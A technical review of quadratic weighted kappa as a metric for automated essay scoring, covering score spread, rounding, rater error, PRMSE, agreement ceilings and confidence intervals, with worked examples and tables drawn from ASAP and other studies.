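Doewes and colleagues also altered a real set of results. Their model for ASAP prompt 4, which has a 0–3 scale, matched the human score on 66% of essays and had a QWK of 0.765. They moved exact agreements from other scores to the score of 1 and left the disagreements unchanged. Accuracy stayed at 66%, but QWK fell to 0.599, which fails the 0.70 rule. When they moved the large block of agreements from the score of 1 to the end of the scale, QWK rose to 0.855.

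In their figures for weighted agreement, the MSE in score points was about 0.38 in both of the last two versions. But the MSE expected from shuffled scores was 0.95 with the block at 1, near the other scores, and 2.6 with the block at the end.

These altered tables do not come from any real class, and each one describes a different population of students. If a machine correctly gives a thousand similar essays the same score, that is little evidence that it can separate good writing from bad, so a low QWK is appropriate if the aim is to measure that ability. The objection to using 0.70 as a pass mark still holds, because whether the machine passes depends on the students as well as on the machine.

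Critics also dispute the idea of chance behind the correction. As Yannakoudakis and Cummins summarize the argument, kappa assumes that raters guess at random on every essay, in fixed proportions. Trained raters do not behave like that, so the formula overstates how much of their agreement is luck. Defenders of QWK do not need this assumption, since they can read the denominator as the error that would result from shuffling the same scores among the essays. QWK then compares the actual error with that baseline, without estimating how often anyone guessed.

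Warrens prefers linear weights, as do Doewes and colleagues. In Warrens's three-point example, the linearly weighted kappa rises from 0.34 to 0.48 and 0.54 as agreement increases. But linear weights do not remove the prevalence effect. Kappa for the ten bunched essays is −0.11 with linear weights and −0.18 with none. Linear weights would also need a new threshold. *The Dependence of Chance-Corrected Weighted Agreement Coefficients on the Power Parameter* (van Oest, 2023) cites a comparison of 20 published tables, in 19 of which squared weights gave the higher value. Van Oest advises researchers to choose the weights before collecting data, and gives regrading exams as a case for weights stricter than squared ones.

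### Scale length and rounding

In *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*, Brenner and Kliebsch (1996) found that QWK should increase with the number of categories under a broad variety of conditions, and that linearly weighted kappa is less sensitive to that number. Yannakoudakis and Cummins saw the same pattern when they merged the 40 score points on their exam scripts into progressively fewer groups, down to three. QWK fell more than any other coefficient they tested.

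Short scales lower QWK because they discard information. Suppose two raters' impressions of a set of essays are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.80. If each rater passes the essays they consider above average and fails the rest, QWK is 0.59. If each instead rounds their impressions to a scale with points half a standard deviation apart, QWK is about 0.78.

Larger numbers alone do not change QWK. Doubling every human and machine score multiplies both the MSE and the denominator by four. Doewes and colleagues illustrate the scale effect with three essays. Scores of 1, 2, 3 against 2, 1, 3 give a QWK of 0.50, while 1, 2, 4 against 2, 1, 4 give 0.78. Only the distance between the best essay and the other two changed, so this is another effect of spread.

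In their main experiment, Doewes and colleagues trained models to predict the higher, the mean or the sum of the two human raters' scores for each ASAP essay. QWK was highest for the sum on all six prompts they used and with all three learning algorithms. They attribute this to the sum's longer scale and conclude that developers can always maximize QWK by summing the raters' scores.

The sum of two scores is exactly twice their mean, however, so the change of scale alone cannot be the cause. Rounding is a better explanation. If the raters give a 3 and a 4, the sum is 7, but the mean is 3.5, which has to be rounded to 3 or 4 on a whole-number scale. Unweighted kappa provides a check because it ignores the distance between scores, so relabeling them cannot change it. On prompt 1 it was 0.525 for the mean and 0.347 for the sum, so the two sets of scores did not have the same categories.

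Rounding also makes predictions about the size of the gain. Two raters who agree leave nothing to round, so the gain should be larger where raters disagree more often. It should be small on a long scale, where half a point matters little. The table compares the results for one of the algorithms, gradient boosting, with the human agreement rates that Ormerod, Malhotra and Jafari (2021), in *Automated essay scoring using efficient transformer-based language models*, list for each prompt:

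| ASAP prompt | One rater's scale | Exact agreement between raters | QWK, mean | QWK, sum | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–6 | 65% | 0.714 | 0.784 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 0–3 | 75% | 0.675 | 0.702 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0–3 | 77% | 0.774 | 0.808 | 0.034 |
| 5 | 0–4 | 58% | 0.811 | 0.864 | 0.053 |
| 6 | 0–4 | 62% | 0.793 | 0.855 | 0.062 |
| 7 | 0–12 | 29% | 0.768 | 0.778 | 0.010 |

Both predictions hold. Among the prompts with short scales, the gain is smallest for prompts 3 and 4, where the raters agreed most often. The gain is smallest of all for prompt 7, which has the longest scale, even though its raters seldom agreed exactly. The sample is only six prompts, but the other two algorithms show the same pattern.

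The size of the gain is plausible too. On prompt 1 the raters disagreed on about 35% of essays, and moving that many targets by half a point adds about 0.09 to the MSE. Rounding the model's predictions to whole points instead of half points adds about 0.06. If the scores have a standard deviation of around 0.85 points, an extra 0.15 in MSE would lower a QWK of 0.78 to 0.71, which is the difference in the table. Summing keeps the half points that rounding discards, so a testing program that averages two scores without rounding would get the same QWK as one that adds them.

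Scale length also explains how two ASAP prompts can have the same QWK but very different rates of exact agreement. The QWK between the two human raters is 0.721 on both prompt 1 and prompt 7, but they gave the same score to 65.3% of essays on prompt 1 and only 29.2% on prompt 7. *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (Ormerod and Kwako, 2024) lists the same figures for human–human agreement. If the two raters have the same mean and spread, a QWK of 0.721 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.75 standard deviations on any scale. On prompt 1's 1–6 scale, many differences of that size disappear when raters choose a whole number, while on prompt 7's 0–12 scale most of them remain. The raters were equally good at separating stronger essays from weaker ones on the two prompts, but a student who asked for a second opinion would be much more likely to get a different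 score on prompt 7.

These human figures are also hard to compare with the models' figures. Ormerod and Kwako note that models for prompts 1, 7 and 8 learn to predict the sum of two human scores, which has a different range from the single scores used to compute the human–human QWK. A model can exceed 0.721 on prompt 1 partly because the summed score is finer-grained and less noisy than one rater's score.

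### Pooling essays from different tasks

Mixing tasks with different average scores widens the spread of scores, as a more varied group of students does. Suppose the human and machine scores for the ten bunched essays centered on 2 instead of 4, and a second task produced the same pattern centered on 5. The machine's QWK is 0 on each task. For all twenty essays together, the MSE is still 0.4, but the human and machine variances each rise from 0.2 to 2.45, and QWK is 1 − 0.4/4.9 = 0.92. A program that ignored the writing and gave every essay a 2 on the first task and a 5 on the second would reach 0.96.

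Researchers who use ASAP usually avoid this problem by calculating QWK for each prompt and averaging the results, as Ormerod and colleagues do. The problem can return when a study scores several traits of each essay and pools the scores. Wang and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with Meta's Llama 3. When each model scored all nine criteria in one response, the QWK between them averaged 0.29 when calculated separately for each criterion, but was 0.45 when calculated on all the scores together. Both models gave high marks for the choice of sources and low marks for the use of connecting words, and the pooled QWK counted this shared pattern as agreement about the essays.

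Pooling can lower QWK when two raters disagree about which tasks or traits deserve high marks. QWK between GPT-4o and one of the human assessors averaged 0.14 across criteria, but the pooled value was 0.03, lower than for any single criterion. That assessor gave the lowest average marks for the choice and use of sources, while GPT-4o was harshest on coherence and connecting words.

### What researchers report alongside it

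Some recent studies report the spread of the scores to help readers interpret QWK. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) gives the standard deviations of the model's and the human scores, which show whether the model uses too little of the scale. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) lists sensitivity to score distributions and scale definitions among QWK's known limitations. It also reports a rank correlation and weighted F1, which measures how accurately a model assigns each score and gives common scores more weight.

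*Exposía* (2026), a study of how people and language models assess students' research proposals, reports quadratic weighted agreement, which has no chance correction, alongside Krippendorff's alpha, which does. Quadratic weighted agreement divides the squared error by the square of the scale's full range, so its denominator doesn't depend on the distribution of the scores. But almost any system looks good on this measure when scores bunch together. On a 1–6 scale, the machine that scored the ten bunched essays gets 0.984, and the program that gives every essay a 4 gets 0.992.

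The mean and standard deviation of each set of scores, together with the MSE, are more useful. A reader can use them to recalculate QWK with the variance identity and to estimate how QWK would change if errors of the same size occurred in a group of students with a wider or narrower range of scores.

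## The case that the human scores are the weak point

QWK treats the human scores as correct, even when the spread of the scores is taken into account. Measurement specialists, many of them at ETS, object to this because trained raters often disagree about the same essay, so the scores a machine has to match contain errors. *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) reports that the correlation between the two ASAP raters ranges from 0.63 to 0.85 depending on the prompt. Studies of language models often don't account for these errors. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, for example, uses the name "Human Consensus Score" for whatever reference score the dataset supplies.

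Specialists complain that QWK mixes the machine's errors with the human raters' errors, so the same machine looks better or worse depending on the raters.

### True scores and reliability

Classical test theory writes a human score $h$ as the sum of two parts, $h = T + e$. $T$ is the essay's true score, the average score it would get from a very large pool of raters, and $e$ is the error of the rater who happened to read it. The theory assumes that these errors average zero, have nothing to do with the true score and are unrelated from one rater to the next. The variances then add up, and the reliability $R$ is the share of the variance in human scores that comes from true scores:

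$$s_h^2 = s_T^2 + s_e^2 \qquad\qquad R = \frac{s_T^2}{s_h^2}$$

If human scores have a variance of 1.2 and the errors in them have a variance of 0.3, the reliability is 0.75 and a rater is typically off by about half a point.

Nobody can observe a true score, but researchers can still estimate the reliability. Two raters who read the same essays have only $T$ in common, so the covariance of their scores is $s_T^2$ and the correlation between them equals $R$. The same reasoning applies to a machine. Rater error adds to the variance of the human scores but not to their covariance with the machine's scores, so it lowers the machine's correlation with a human rater:

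$$r_{mh} = r_{mT}\sqrt{R}$$

Here $r_{mh}$ is the machine's correlation with one rater and $r_{mT}$ its correlation with the true scores.

### One machine and four groups of raters

Loukina and colleagues measured the effect on simulated data with known true scores. They generated true scores for 10,000 responses on a 1–6 scale, then simulated scores from 200 raters by adding a random error to each true score and rounding to a whole number. The raters formed four groups of 50, within which pairs of raters correlated at 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80 on average. The team also simulated 25 scoring systems, which ranged from no more accurate than giving every response the average score to almost perfect.

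They then took one good system, whose scores accounted for 80% of the variance in true scores, and compared those same scores with pairs of raters from each group. The system's correlation with the average of two raters was 0.69 for the least consistent group and 0.86 for the most consistent. QWK also rose with the quality of the raters.

The formula above predicts both figures. The system's correlation with the true scores was 0.91. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of two raters' scores has a reliability of 0.57 in the worst group and 0.89 in the best. Multiplying 0.91 by the square roots of these reliabilities gives 0.69 and 0.86.

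A common remedy is to subtract the machine's agreement with human raters from the raters' agreement with each other, as in the rule that a machine's QWK with human raters should be less than 0.10 below human–human QWK. In the simulation, this difference was −0.05 with the best raters and −0.30 with the worst, where a negative value means that the machine agreed with the raters better than they agreed with each other. The subtraction overcorrects, because poor raters made the system's correlation look worse but made its advantage over people look six times as large.

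The team also gave each of the 25 systems its own pair of raters, as happens when research groups test on different datasets. Some nearly perfect systems then ranked below others that accounted for only 65% of the variance in true scores when the ranking used the difference from human–human agreement. When all the systems faced the same two raters, the ranking was correct on every measure. Rater error is therefore a smaller problem when comparing systems on the same essays than when comparing results across datasets or applying a fixed threshold such as 0.70.

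Random errors also seem to do less harm in training than in testing. Loukina and colleagues cite their earlier work on scoring spoken English, in which training on cleaner scores gave no advantage but the choice of test set greatly changed the results. However, ETS reports that when human–human QWK is below 0.60, the models it trains are nearly always too inaccurate to use.

### Correcting the correlation

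Dividing by the square root of the reliability turns the observed correlation into an estimate of the correlation with true scores:

$$r_{mT} = \frac{r_{mh}}{\sqrt{R}}$$

Suppose two machines each correlate at 0.70 with a human rater, but on different tests:

| Correlation between raters | Machine's correlation with one rater | Estimated correlation with true scores | Share of true-score variance |
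|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 65% |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 98% |

The first machine misses about a third of the differences among the essays. The second is close to perfect, and almost all of its apparent error comes from the raters. If the raters' scores on its test had correlated below 0.49, even a machine that gave every essay its exact true score could not have reached 0.70.

The correction can also give impossible values. When raters correlate at 0.45, an observed 0.70 becomes 1.04. A result above 1 means that the sample was too small or that an assumption failed, for example because the machine had learned the habits of the rater it was tested against.

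### PRMSE

Like any correlation, the corrected one ignores a machine that is too harsh or uses too little of the scale. PRMSE, the proportional reduction in mean squared error, counts these faults as well:

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } (m - T)^2}{s_T^2}$$

The numerator is the machine's MSE against the true scores. The denominator is the MSE from giving every essay the average score. PRMSE is 1 when the machine's predictions are perfect, 0 when they are only as accurate as the average score, and negative when they are less accurate.

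The true scores are unknown, but both quantities can be estimated if some essays have two human scores. Half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the error variance $s_e^2$, because the difference contains one error from each rater. Subtracting $s_e^2$ from the machine's MSE against a single rater gives the MSE against the true scores, and subtracting it from the variance of the human scores gives $s_T^2$.

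In the first ten-essay example, the human variance was 1.2, the machine's MSE was 0.4 and QWK was 0.78. Suppose the same pattern held over thousands of essays and a second person scored them too. PRMSE would depend on how far the two people differed:

| Average squared difference between raters | Rater error variance | Machine's MSE against true scores | Variance of true scores | PRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
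| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.89 |

QWK is 0.78 in every row. When the average squared difference between the raters is 0.4, the second rater differs from the first as much as the machine does, and a human rater's PRMSE would also be 0.80.

Casabianca and colleagues split PRMSE into three parts:

$$\text{PRMSE} = r_{mT}^2 - \left(r_{mT} - \frac{s_m}{s_T}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\bar m - \bar T}{s_T}\right)^2$$

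The first term is the squared correlation with the true scores, which is the highest PRMSE the machine can reach. The other two are penalties for the wrong spread and the wrong mean. Rescaling the scores can remove both penalties, but only a better model can raise the correlation.

PRMSE is highest at a narrower spread of machine scores than QWK is. PRMSE peaks when the machine's standard deviation is $r_{mT}$ times that of the true scores, while QWK peaks when it matches that of the human scores, which is larger because of rater error. The machine that correlates at 0.70 with raters whose reliability is 0.75 has a QWK of 0.70 and a PRMSE of 0.53 when scaled to maximize QWK, and a QWK of 0.66 and a PRMSE of 0.65 when scaled to maximize PRMSE. The choice of scaling hardly matters for a very accurate machine. On one question Casabianca and colleagues studied, matching the machine's mean and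 spread to the human raters' lowered PRMSE only from 0.986 to 0.980.

A case study in ETS's guide to scoring gives both statistics for five social studies questions with short answers:

| Question | Human–human QWK | Machine–human QWK | PRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The machine's QWK with human raters was about equally low on questions 1 and 4. But the raters agreed closely with each other on question 1, so nearly all of the disagreement there came from the machine's errors, and its PRMSE was half that on question 4. The testing program left question 1 out of the reported scores, partly because of these results. On questions 2 to 4, the machine matched a human rater better than a second person did, but its PRMSE was still below 0.70 on all three, even with the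 correction for rater error.

### What PRMSE leaves unsolved

Estimating PRMSE reliably takes many double-scored essays. Loukina and colleagues recommend a random sample of at least 1,000 responses, or perhaps 500 if the raters correlate above 0.65. With 100 double-scored responses and inconsistent raters, some of their estimates were around 1.6, although the true value cannot exceed 1. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports PRMSE and QWK for four language models on Massachusetts state test questions, using 110 to 310 responses for each result. Its PRMSE of 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 4's reading comprehension scores, compared with a QWK of 0.89, is based on 113 responses and could easily be off by 0.1.

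PRMSE removes the effect of rater error but still depends on the spread of the true scores, although Tian and colleagues also list robustness to score distributions among its advantages over QWK. The denominator in its formula is the variance of the true scores, so PRMSE falls when students are more alike. A machine with an MSE of 0.2 against the true scores has a PRMSE of 0.80 if their variance is 1.0 and 0.50 if it is 0.4.

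There is no agreed threshold, but ETS offers rules of thumb. It treats 0.70 as a minimum and 0.95 as the level at which a program can use machine and human scores interchangeably. The minimum is based on human raters. A rater's squared correlation with the true scores equals the reliability, and testing programs often want a reliability of at least 0.70. ETS sets the much higher standard of 0.95 for machines because their errors may be related to other things about the student, while a human rater's errors should not be.

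Casabianca and colleagues tested how a low PRMSE affects students' results. They altered the machine's scores on one question, worth 0 to 2 points, in an English test that 11,532 schoolchildren had taken, and recalculated the results. In a shortened version of the test, where the question carried about 9% of the points, 98.8% of students got the same performance level with the original machine scores (PRMSE 0.99) as with human scores. Adding noise until PRMSE fell to 0.46 reduced this to 90.0%.

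Two other alterations had almost the same PRMSE but very different effects on students' levels. Widening the spread of the machine's scores gave a PRMSE of 0.68 and left 98.7% of students at the same level. Raising the machine's scores gave 0.66 and left only 92.2% at the same level. QWK did not track the harm to students either, since it was higher for the raised scores (0.78) than for a noisier version (0.67) that kept 95.8% of students at the same level.

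PRMSE and QWK can also conflict. Casabianca and colleagues mention a question with a PRMSE of 0.25, which is very poor, a QWK of 0.86 and almost no difference between the human and machine means. The variance identity rules out a difference in spread as the full explanation. If the spreads match, a QWK of 0.86 means the machine's MSE is 28% of the human variance. PRMSE would then be 0.72 before any correction for rater error, and the correction can only raise it. Even with the largest mismatch in spread that a QWK of 0.86 allows, PRMSE stays above 0.4.

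The two figures must therefore describe different sets of essays or different versions of the scores. Rounding could produce such a gap. Suppose a machine gave 0.55 to every right answer and 0.45 to every wrong one on a one-point question. Its QWK would be 1 after rounding, but its PRMSE before rounding would be 0.19 if half the answers were right and the raters made no errors.

### Ceilings for QWK

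Researchers who want to keep using QWK can estimate the highest value it could reach with the raters they have. Uto derived two such limits for benchmarks whose target is the average of two raters' scores. That average, $Y$, has reliability $R_2 = 2R/(1+R)$ by the Spearman–Brown formula.

A perfect machine would know every true score. Its covariance with $Y$ is $s_T^2$, because the raters' errors are unrelated to $T$, so its correlation with $Y$ is

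$$\frac{s_T^2}{s_T\, s_Y} = \frac{s_T}{s_Y} = \sqrt{R_2}$$

In its concordance form, QWK equals the correlation between two sets of scores when their means and spreads match. Uto therefore takes $\sqrt{R_2}$ as the theoretical upper limit on the expected QWK of any machine.

The human-like ceiling is the QWK of a machine that makes errors as large as those of one rater. Its scores vary as much as a single rater's, so its correlation with $Y$ is

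$$\frac{s_T^2}{s_h\, s_Y} = \sqrt{R \times R_2}$$

Human–human QWK is at most $R$, which is lower than both ceilings unless the raters are perfect. On ASAP prompt 1, the raters' QWK of 0.721 gives an $R_2$ of 0.838, a human-like ceiling of 0.777 and a theoretical ceiling of 0.915.

A machine that reported the true scores exactly would get a kappa slightly below the theoretical ceiling, because true scores vary less than scores that contain errors. On prompt 1 its kappa would be 0.912, and it would have to exaggerate the differences between essays to gain the last 0.003.

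Uto tested the theoretical ceiling on QWK using simulated scores from 0 to 10. When the raters' errors had a standard deviation of 3 points, the QWK between two raters was only 0.48. The estimated ceiling was 0.81, close to the 0.80 that the true scores reached.

Uto then estimated the ceilings for ASAP and for ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners that pairs of raters from a pool of 26 had scored on six traits. The table compares the averages with the results of BERT, a language model from 2018 that Uto trained on the scored essays:

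| | Theoretical ceiling | Human-like ceiling | Human–human QWK | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | 0.926 | 0.805 | 0.754 | 0.752 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.816 | 0.577 | 0.501 | 0.538 |

BERT equaled human raters on ASAP and beat them on ELLIPSE by the usual comparison, but it scored below a single rater on both when judged by the human-like ceilings. Two stronger systems scored above those ceilings, one with 0.817 on ASAP and the other with 0.685 on ELLIPSE, although their test conditions differed somewhat from Uto's.

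The ceilings do not account for rounding. BERT beat the human-like ceiling only on ASAP prompts 1, 7 and 8, the three for which Uto added the raters' scores instead of averaging and rounding them. Rounding probably lowered BERT's kappa on some of the other prompts, but it cannot explain a gap as large as the one on prompt 2, where BERT reached 0.698 and the human-like ceiling was 0.855.

### Beating human–human agreement

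The average of two raters' scores is a less noisy target than one rater's score, so a machine compared with the average has an advantage over raters compared with each other. Its QWK can be higher than the human–human QWK even when it is less accurate than either rater.

The formulas give the size of the advantage. A machine with the right mean and spread matches the human–human QWK when its correlation with the true scores is $R/\sqrt{R_2}$. On ASAP prompt 1 that is 0.79, while a single rater's correlation with the true scores is 0.85. BERT and the raters had the same QWK, but dividing BERT's average correlation on ASAP, 0.759, by the theoretical ceiling gives a correlation of about 0.82 with the true scores, lower than the roughly 0.87 for one rater.

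The human-like ceiling describes an average member of the rater pool. On ELLIPSE this is a low standard, because half of the variance in a single rater's scores is error. A careful rater whose typical error was half as large would have a QWK of about 0.73 with the averaged scores, well above human–human QWK and above the stronger system's 0.685.

Similar results occur outside essay scoring. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites a study in which models scored 67% on F1, a common accuracy measure, and people scored 57%. In the paper's own experiments, models did better than people on the cases where the correct label was least certain, but much worse on the clear ones.

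A fairer test compares a model and a second human rater against the same human score. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this for a panel of language models on four sets of ASAP essays, and the models were less accurate than the second rater on three of the sets. Averaging a model's repeated scores for each essay made them more stable but no more accurate. Averaging cancels the errors of independent raters, but a model tends to repeat the same errors each time it scores an essay.

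### When raters share a bias

Human raters can also make the same errors as each other. If they all overrate long essays, for example, averaging their scores does not remove the error, and every formula in this section counts it as part of the true score. Uto acknowledges that the real ceiling may then be lower than the estimate.

Suppose a single rater's scores have a variance of 1. Real differences in quality account for 0.55 of it, a bias that all the raters share for 0.20, and individual error for 0.25. The raters correlate at 0.75, and the theoretical ceiling for the average of two comes out at 0.926, the same as the ASAP average. Now compare two machines:

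| | Highest QWK with the average of two raters | PRMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Judges quality perfectly, without the bias | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Judges quality perfectly and copies the bias | 0.93 | 1.00 |

If the human raters share a bias, a model that reproduces their scores, bias included, gets a perfect kappa, while a model that scores every essay correctly gets a lower one. A model trained on these raters' scores would learn the bias, because copying it reduces the training error.

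Two raters who share a bias also agree more often, so high agreement can make the bias harder to notice. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* points out that agreement statistics cannot establish how inaccurate raters are or in what way. ETS accordingly makes its case for PRMSE conditional on evidence that the raters follow the rubric, are unbiased as a group, and receive essays more or less at random. Double scoring does not provide that evidence, which has to come from outside the scores, for instance from experts who re-mark a sample of essays or from other measures of the same students' writing.

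## How small samples affect it

A published QWK comes from one sample of essays. Another sample from the same students would give a somewhat different value, even if the raters and the machine scored in exactly the same way. These differences grow as the sample shrinks, and test sets in essay scoring are often small. Ormerod and Kwako tested models on 314 to 361 essays for each of the first seven ASAP prompts and 145 for the eighth.

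### Intervals for an observed 0.70

Researchers usually express sampling error as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true value in 95% of samples. The true value here is the QWK over the whole population of essays. If the human and machine scores are roughly normal, with the same mean and spread, QWK varies from sample to sample about as much as a correlation does, so a researcher can borrow the standard method for correlations. It moves the coefficient to a scale, the Fisher transformation, on which the sampling error depends almost entirely on the number of essays $n$:

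$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\text{QWK}}{1-\text{QWK}} \qquad\qquad \text{SE}(z) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

The standard error (SE) is the typical distance between a sample's value and the true one. A QWK of 0.70 has a $z$ of 0.867. With 100 essays, the SE of $z$ is 0.102, so 1.96 SEs either way gives $z$ values of 0.668 and 1.066, which convert back to QWKs of 0.58 and 0.79.

Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, applied the Fisher transformation to 890 QWK values from studies of short-answer scoring. Hardy considers the transformed values approximately normal unless QWK is very close to 1 or −1, but cautions that the model may fit less well where the datasets are imbalanced. In simulations, Moss's *Measures of Agreement with Multiple Raters* found that confidence intervals calculated on the Fisher scale outperform untransformed ones when the sample is small.

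The table gives the interval for an observed QWK of 0.70 at four sample sizes. The last two columns show how often the 0.70 rule would give the wrong result for a machine whose true QWK is slightly below or above the threshold.

| Essays | 95% interval | True 0.65, passes | True 0.75, fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.45–0.85 | 32% | 29% |
| 100 | 0.58–0.79 | 18% | 15% |
| 360 | 0.64–0.75 | 4% | 2% |
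| 1,000 | 0.67–0.73 | under 1% | under 1% |

With 30 essays, the 0.70 rule is only slightly better than chance at telling a true QWK of 0.65 from one of 0.75. A machine needs an observed QWK of about 0.85 on 30 essays, 0.79 on 100 or 0.73 on 1,000 for its whole confidence interval to be above 0.70.

The rule that a machine's QWK should be less than 0.10 below the human–human QWK is also hard to apply to small samples, because the human figure is itself an estimate. On the 145 test essays for ASAP prompt 8, the two raters' QWK was 0.624, with an interval of about 0.51 to 0.71. The machine's threshold could therefore be anywhere from about 0.41 to 0.61.

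### The large-sample standard error

Weighted kappa also has its own standard error, which does not assume normal scores. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969) corrected Cohen's first formulas for it in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, and showed that the old formulas tended to overstate the standard error. In their example, with 200 cases, three categories and a weighted kappa of 0.508, the corrected standard error is 0.057 and the old one 0.060. The corrected figure gives a 95% interval of 0.40 to 0.62.

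For squared weights, the formula reduces to a sum over essays. Each essay contributes

$$d_k = (h_k-m_k)^2 + \text{MSE} - (1-\text{QWK})\left[(h_k-\bar m)^2 + (m_k-\bar h)^2 + s_h^2 + s_m^2\right]$$

and, with $D$ for the denominator of the variance identity,

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{nD}\sqrt{\sum_k d_k^2}$$

The quantity $d_k$ measures how much essay $k$ lowers or raises QWK. It is positive, and lowers QWK, when the two scores are further apart than expected for essays at that point on the scale. It is negative when the scores are close together and far from the average.

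For the first ten-essay example, where QWK was 0.78, the standard error is 0.075 and the interval runs from 0.63 to 0.92. The Fisher method gives 0.29 to 0.94 for the same essays. The formula's interval is narrower because the formula assumes that scores in the population are distributed as they are in the sample. None of the ten essays has a two-point miss, so the formula assumes the population has none either, and ten essays are weak evidence for that.

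The formula fails on the ten bunched essays, where the machine was never more than a point off but QWK was 0. Every $d_k$ is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. The formula is a large-sample approximation, and Vierkant warns in *A SAS Macro for Calculating Bootstrapped Confidence Intervals About a Kappa Coefficient* that it becomes unreliable when there are few cases relative to the number of categories, especially as kappa approaches 1.

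### The bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated sampling. It treats the essays at hand as if they were the whole population and measures how much QWK changes from one random draw to the next:

1. Draw $n$ essays at random from the $n$ in the sample, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Each essay brings both its human score and its machine score.
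2. Calculate QWK for the drawn essays.
3. Repeat the two steps at least 1,000 times.
4. Sort the results. The values at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

Vierkant compared large-sample and bootstrap intervals on 24 cases with a linearly weighted kappa of 0.78. The large-sample interval was 0.58 to 0.99 and the bootstrap interval was 0.53 to 0.96. A kappa near 1 can fall much further than it can rise, so its sampling distribution is skewed to the left. The large-sample interval does not account for this skew and can even extend past 1, which the bootstrap interval cannot do because no resample has a kappa above 1. Vierkant's program leaves out resamples for which kappa is undefined.

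The two scores of an essay have to stay together in step 1, because QWK measures agreement between scores of the same essay. The code in *95% Bootstrap confidence intervals for Brennan and Prediger (1981) kappa*, a web page from MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, draws each rater's scores separately, so it pairs one rater's score for one essay with the other's score for a different essay. In the first ten-essay example, exact agreement would drop from 60% to an average of 28%, the rate expected by chance, and the resampled QWKs would scatter around 0 instead of 0.78. The resulting interval shows what unrelated scores would produce, whatever the real agreement was.

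When several scores come from one student, the bootstrap should resample whole students, because essays by the same writer tend to be similar, and so do a machine's errors on them. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) estimates the uncertainty in human agreement by resampling individual marked items 2,000 times. If each student contributes many items, its intervals are likely to be too narrow.

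Confidence intervals for QWK are still uncommon enough that *Structured Prompting for Arabic Essay Proficiency* (2026) lists them among its contributions. It highlights a peak upper bound of 0.41. An upper bound is only the highest value the sample doesn't rule out, and a smaller sample would have produced a higher one. The lower bound is more useful for deciding whether to trust a system.

The bootstrap can also compare two systems that scored the same essays. Each draw gives a QWK for both systems, and the interval for the difference shows whether the gap could be due to sampling error. Part of that error usually cancels because both systems are compared with the same human scores on the same essays. It does not cancel when the test sets are separate, so two equally good systems can easily differ by 0.07 on 360 essays each.

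Vanbelle and Albert, in *A bootstrap method for comparing correlated kappa coefficients*, reanalyzed a study in which two questionnaires screened the same 50 patients for depression. Although the questionnaires' kappas with the medical diagnosis were 0.54 and 0.75, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). In simulations with 50 to 100 subjects and three equal kappas, the test gave false positives in roughly 6% to 9% of cases, slightly above the intended 5%.

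### One rare essay

Both methods depend on the sample containing the kinds of essay that affect QWK most. Suppose someone adds one very weak essay to the ten with bunched scores, and both the human and the machine give it a 1. QWK rises from 0 to 0.80, although the machine's other scores stay the same.

The squared errors still add up to 4. The new essay lies three points below the average of the others, though, so it raises the variance of each set of scores from 0.2 to 0.93. In general, if the two sets of scores have the same mean and the same variance $s^2$, and both sides place an extra essay $d$ points from that mean, then

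$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{2\left(s^2 + \dfrac{d^2}{n+1}\right)}$$

where MSE, $s^2$ and $n$ describe the essays without the extra one. The distance enters as a square and the sample size does not, so a single essay can dominate a small test set. If there were 100 essays in the bunched pattern instead of ten, the same addition would raise QWK to 0.31, and with 1,000 it would raise it to 0.04.

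The machine deserves some credit for identifying the weak essay, since QWK would have stayed at 0 if it had given that essay a 4. But one correct judgment is thin evidence that it would identify the next weak essay, and a table that reports only 0.80 doesn't show that the value depends on one essay.

Rare essays also break the intervals. Suppose that one essay in fifty is of this very weak kind, that both sides always score it 1, and that all the others follow the bunched pattern. The true QWK is 0.47. These are the results to expect from a sample of 30:

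| Very weak essays in the sample | Share of samples | QWK | Fisher interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 0 | −0.36 to 0.36 |
| One | 33% | 0.60 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| Two | 10% | 0.75 | 0.53 to 0.87 |

Only samples with exactly one very weak essay give an interval that contains 0.47, so the nominal 95% interval contains it about a third of the time. The bootstrap does no better for samples without a weak essay, because it only redraws essays already in the sample. When a sample does include one, the bootstrap gives a wide interval, which shows that the estimate is unreliable. About 35% of the draws from the eleven-essay sample leave out the essay scored 1 and have a QWK near 0, while most draws that include it have a high QWK. The interval therefore runs from around 0 to well above 0.80.

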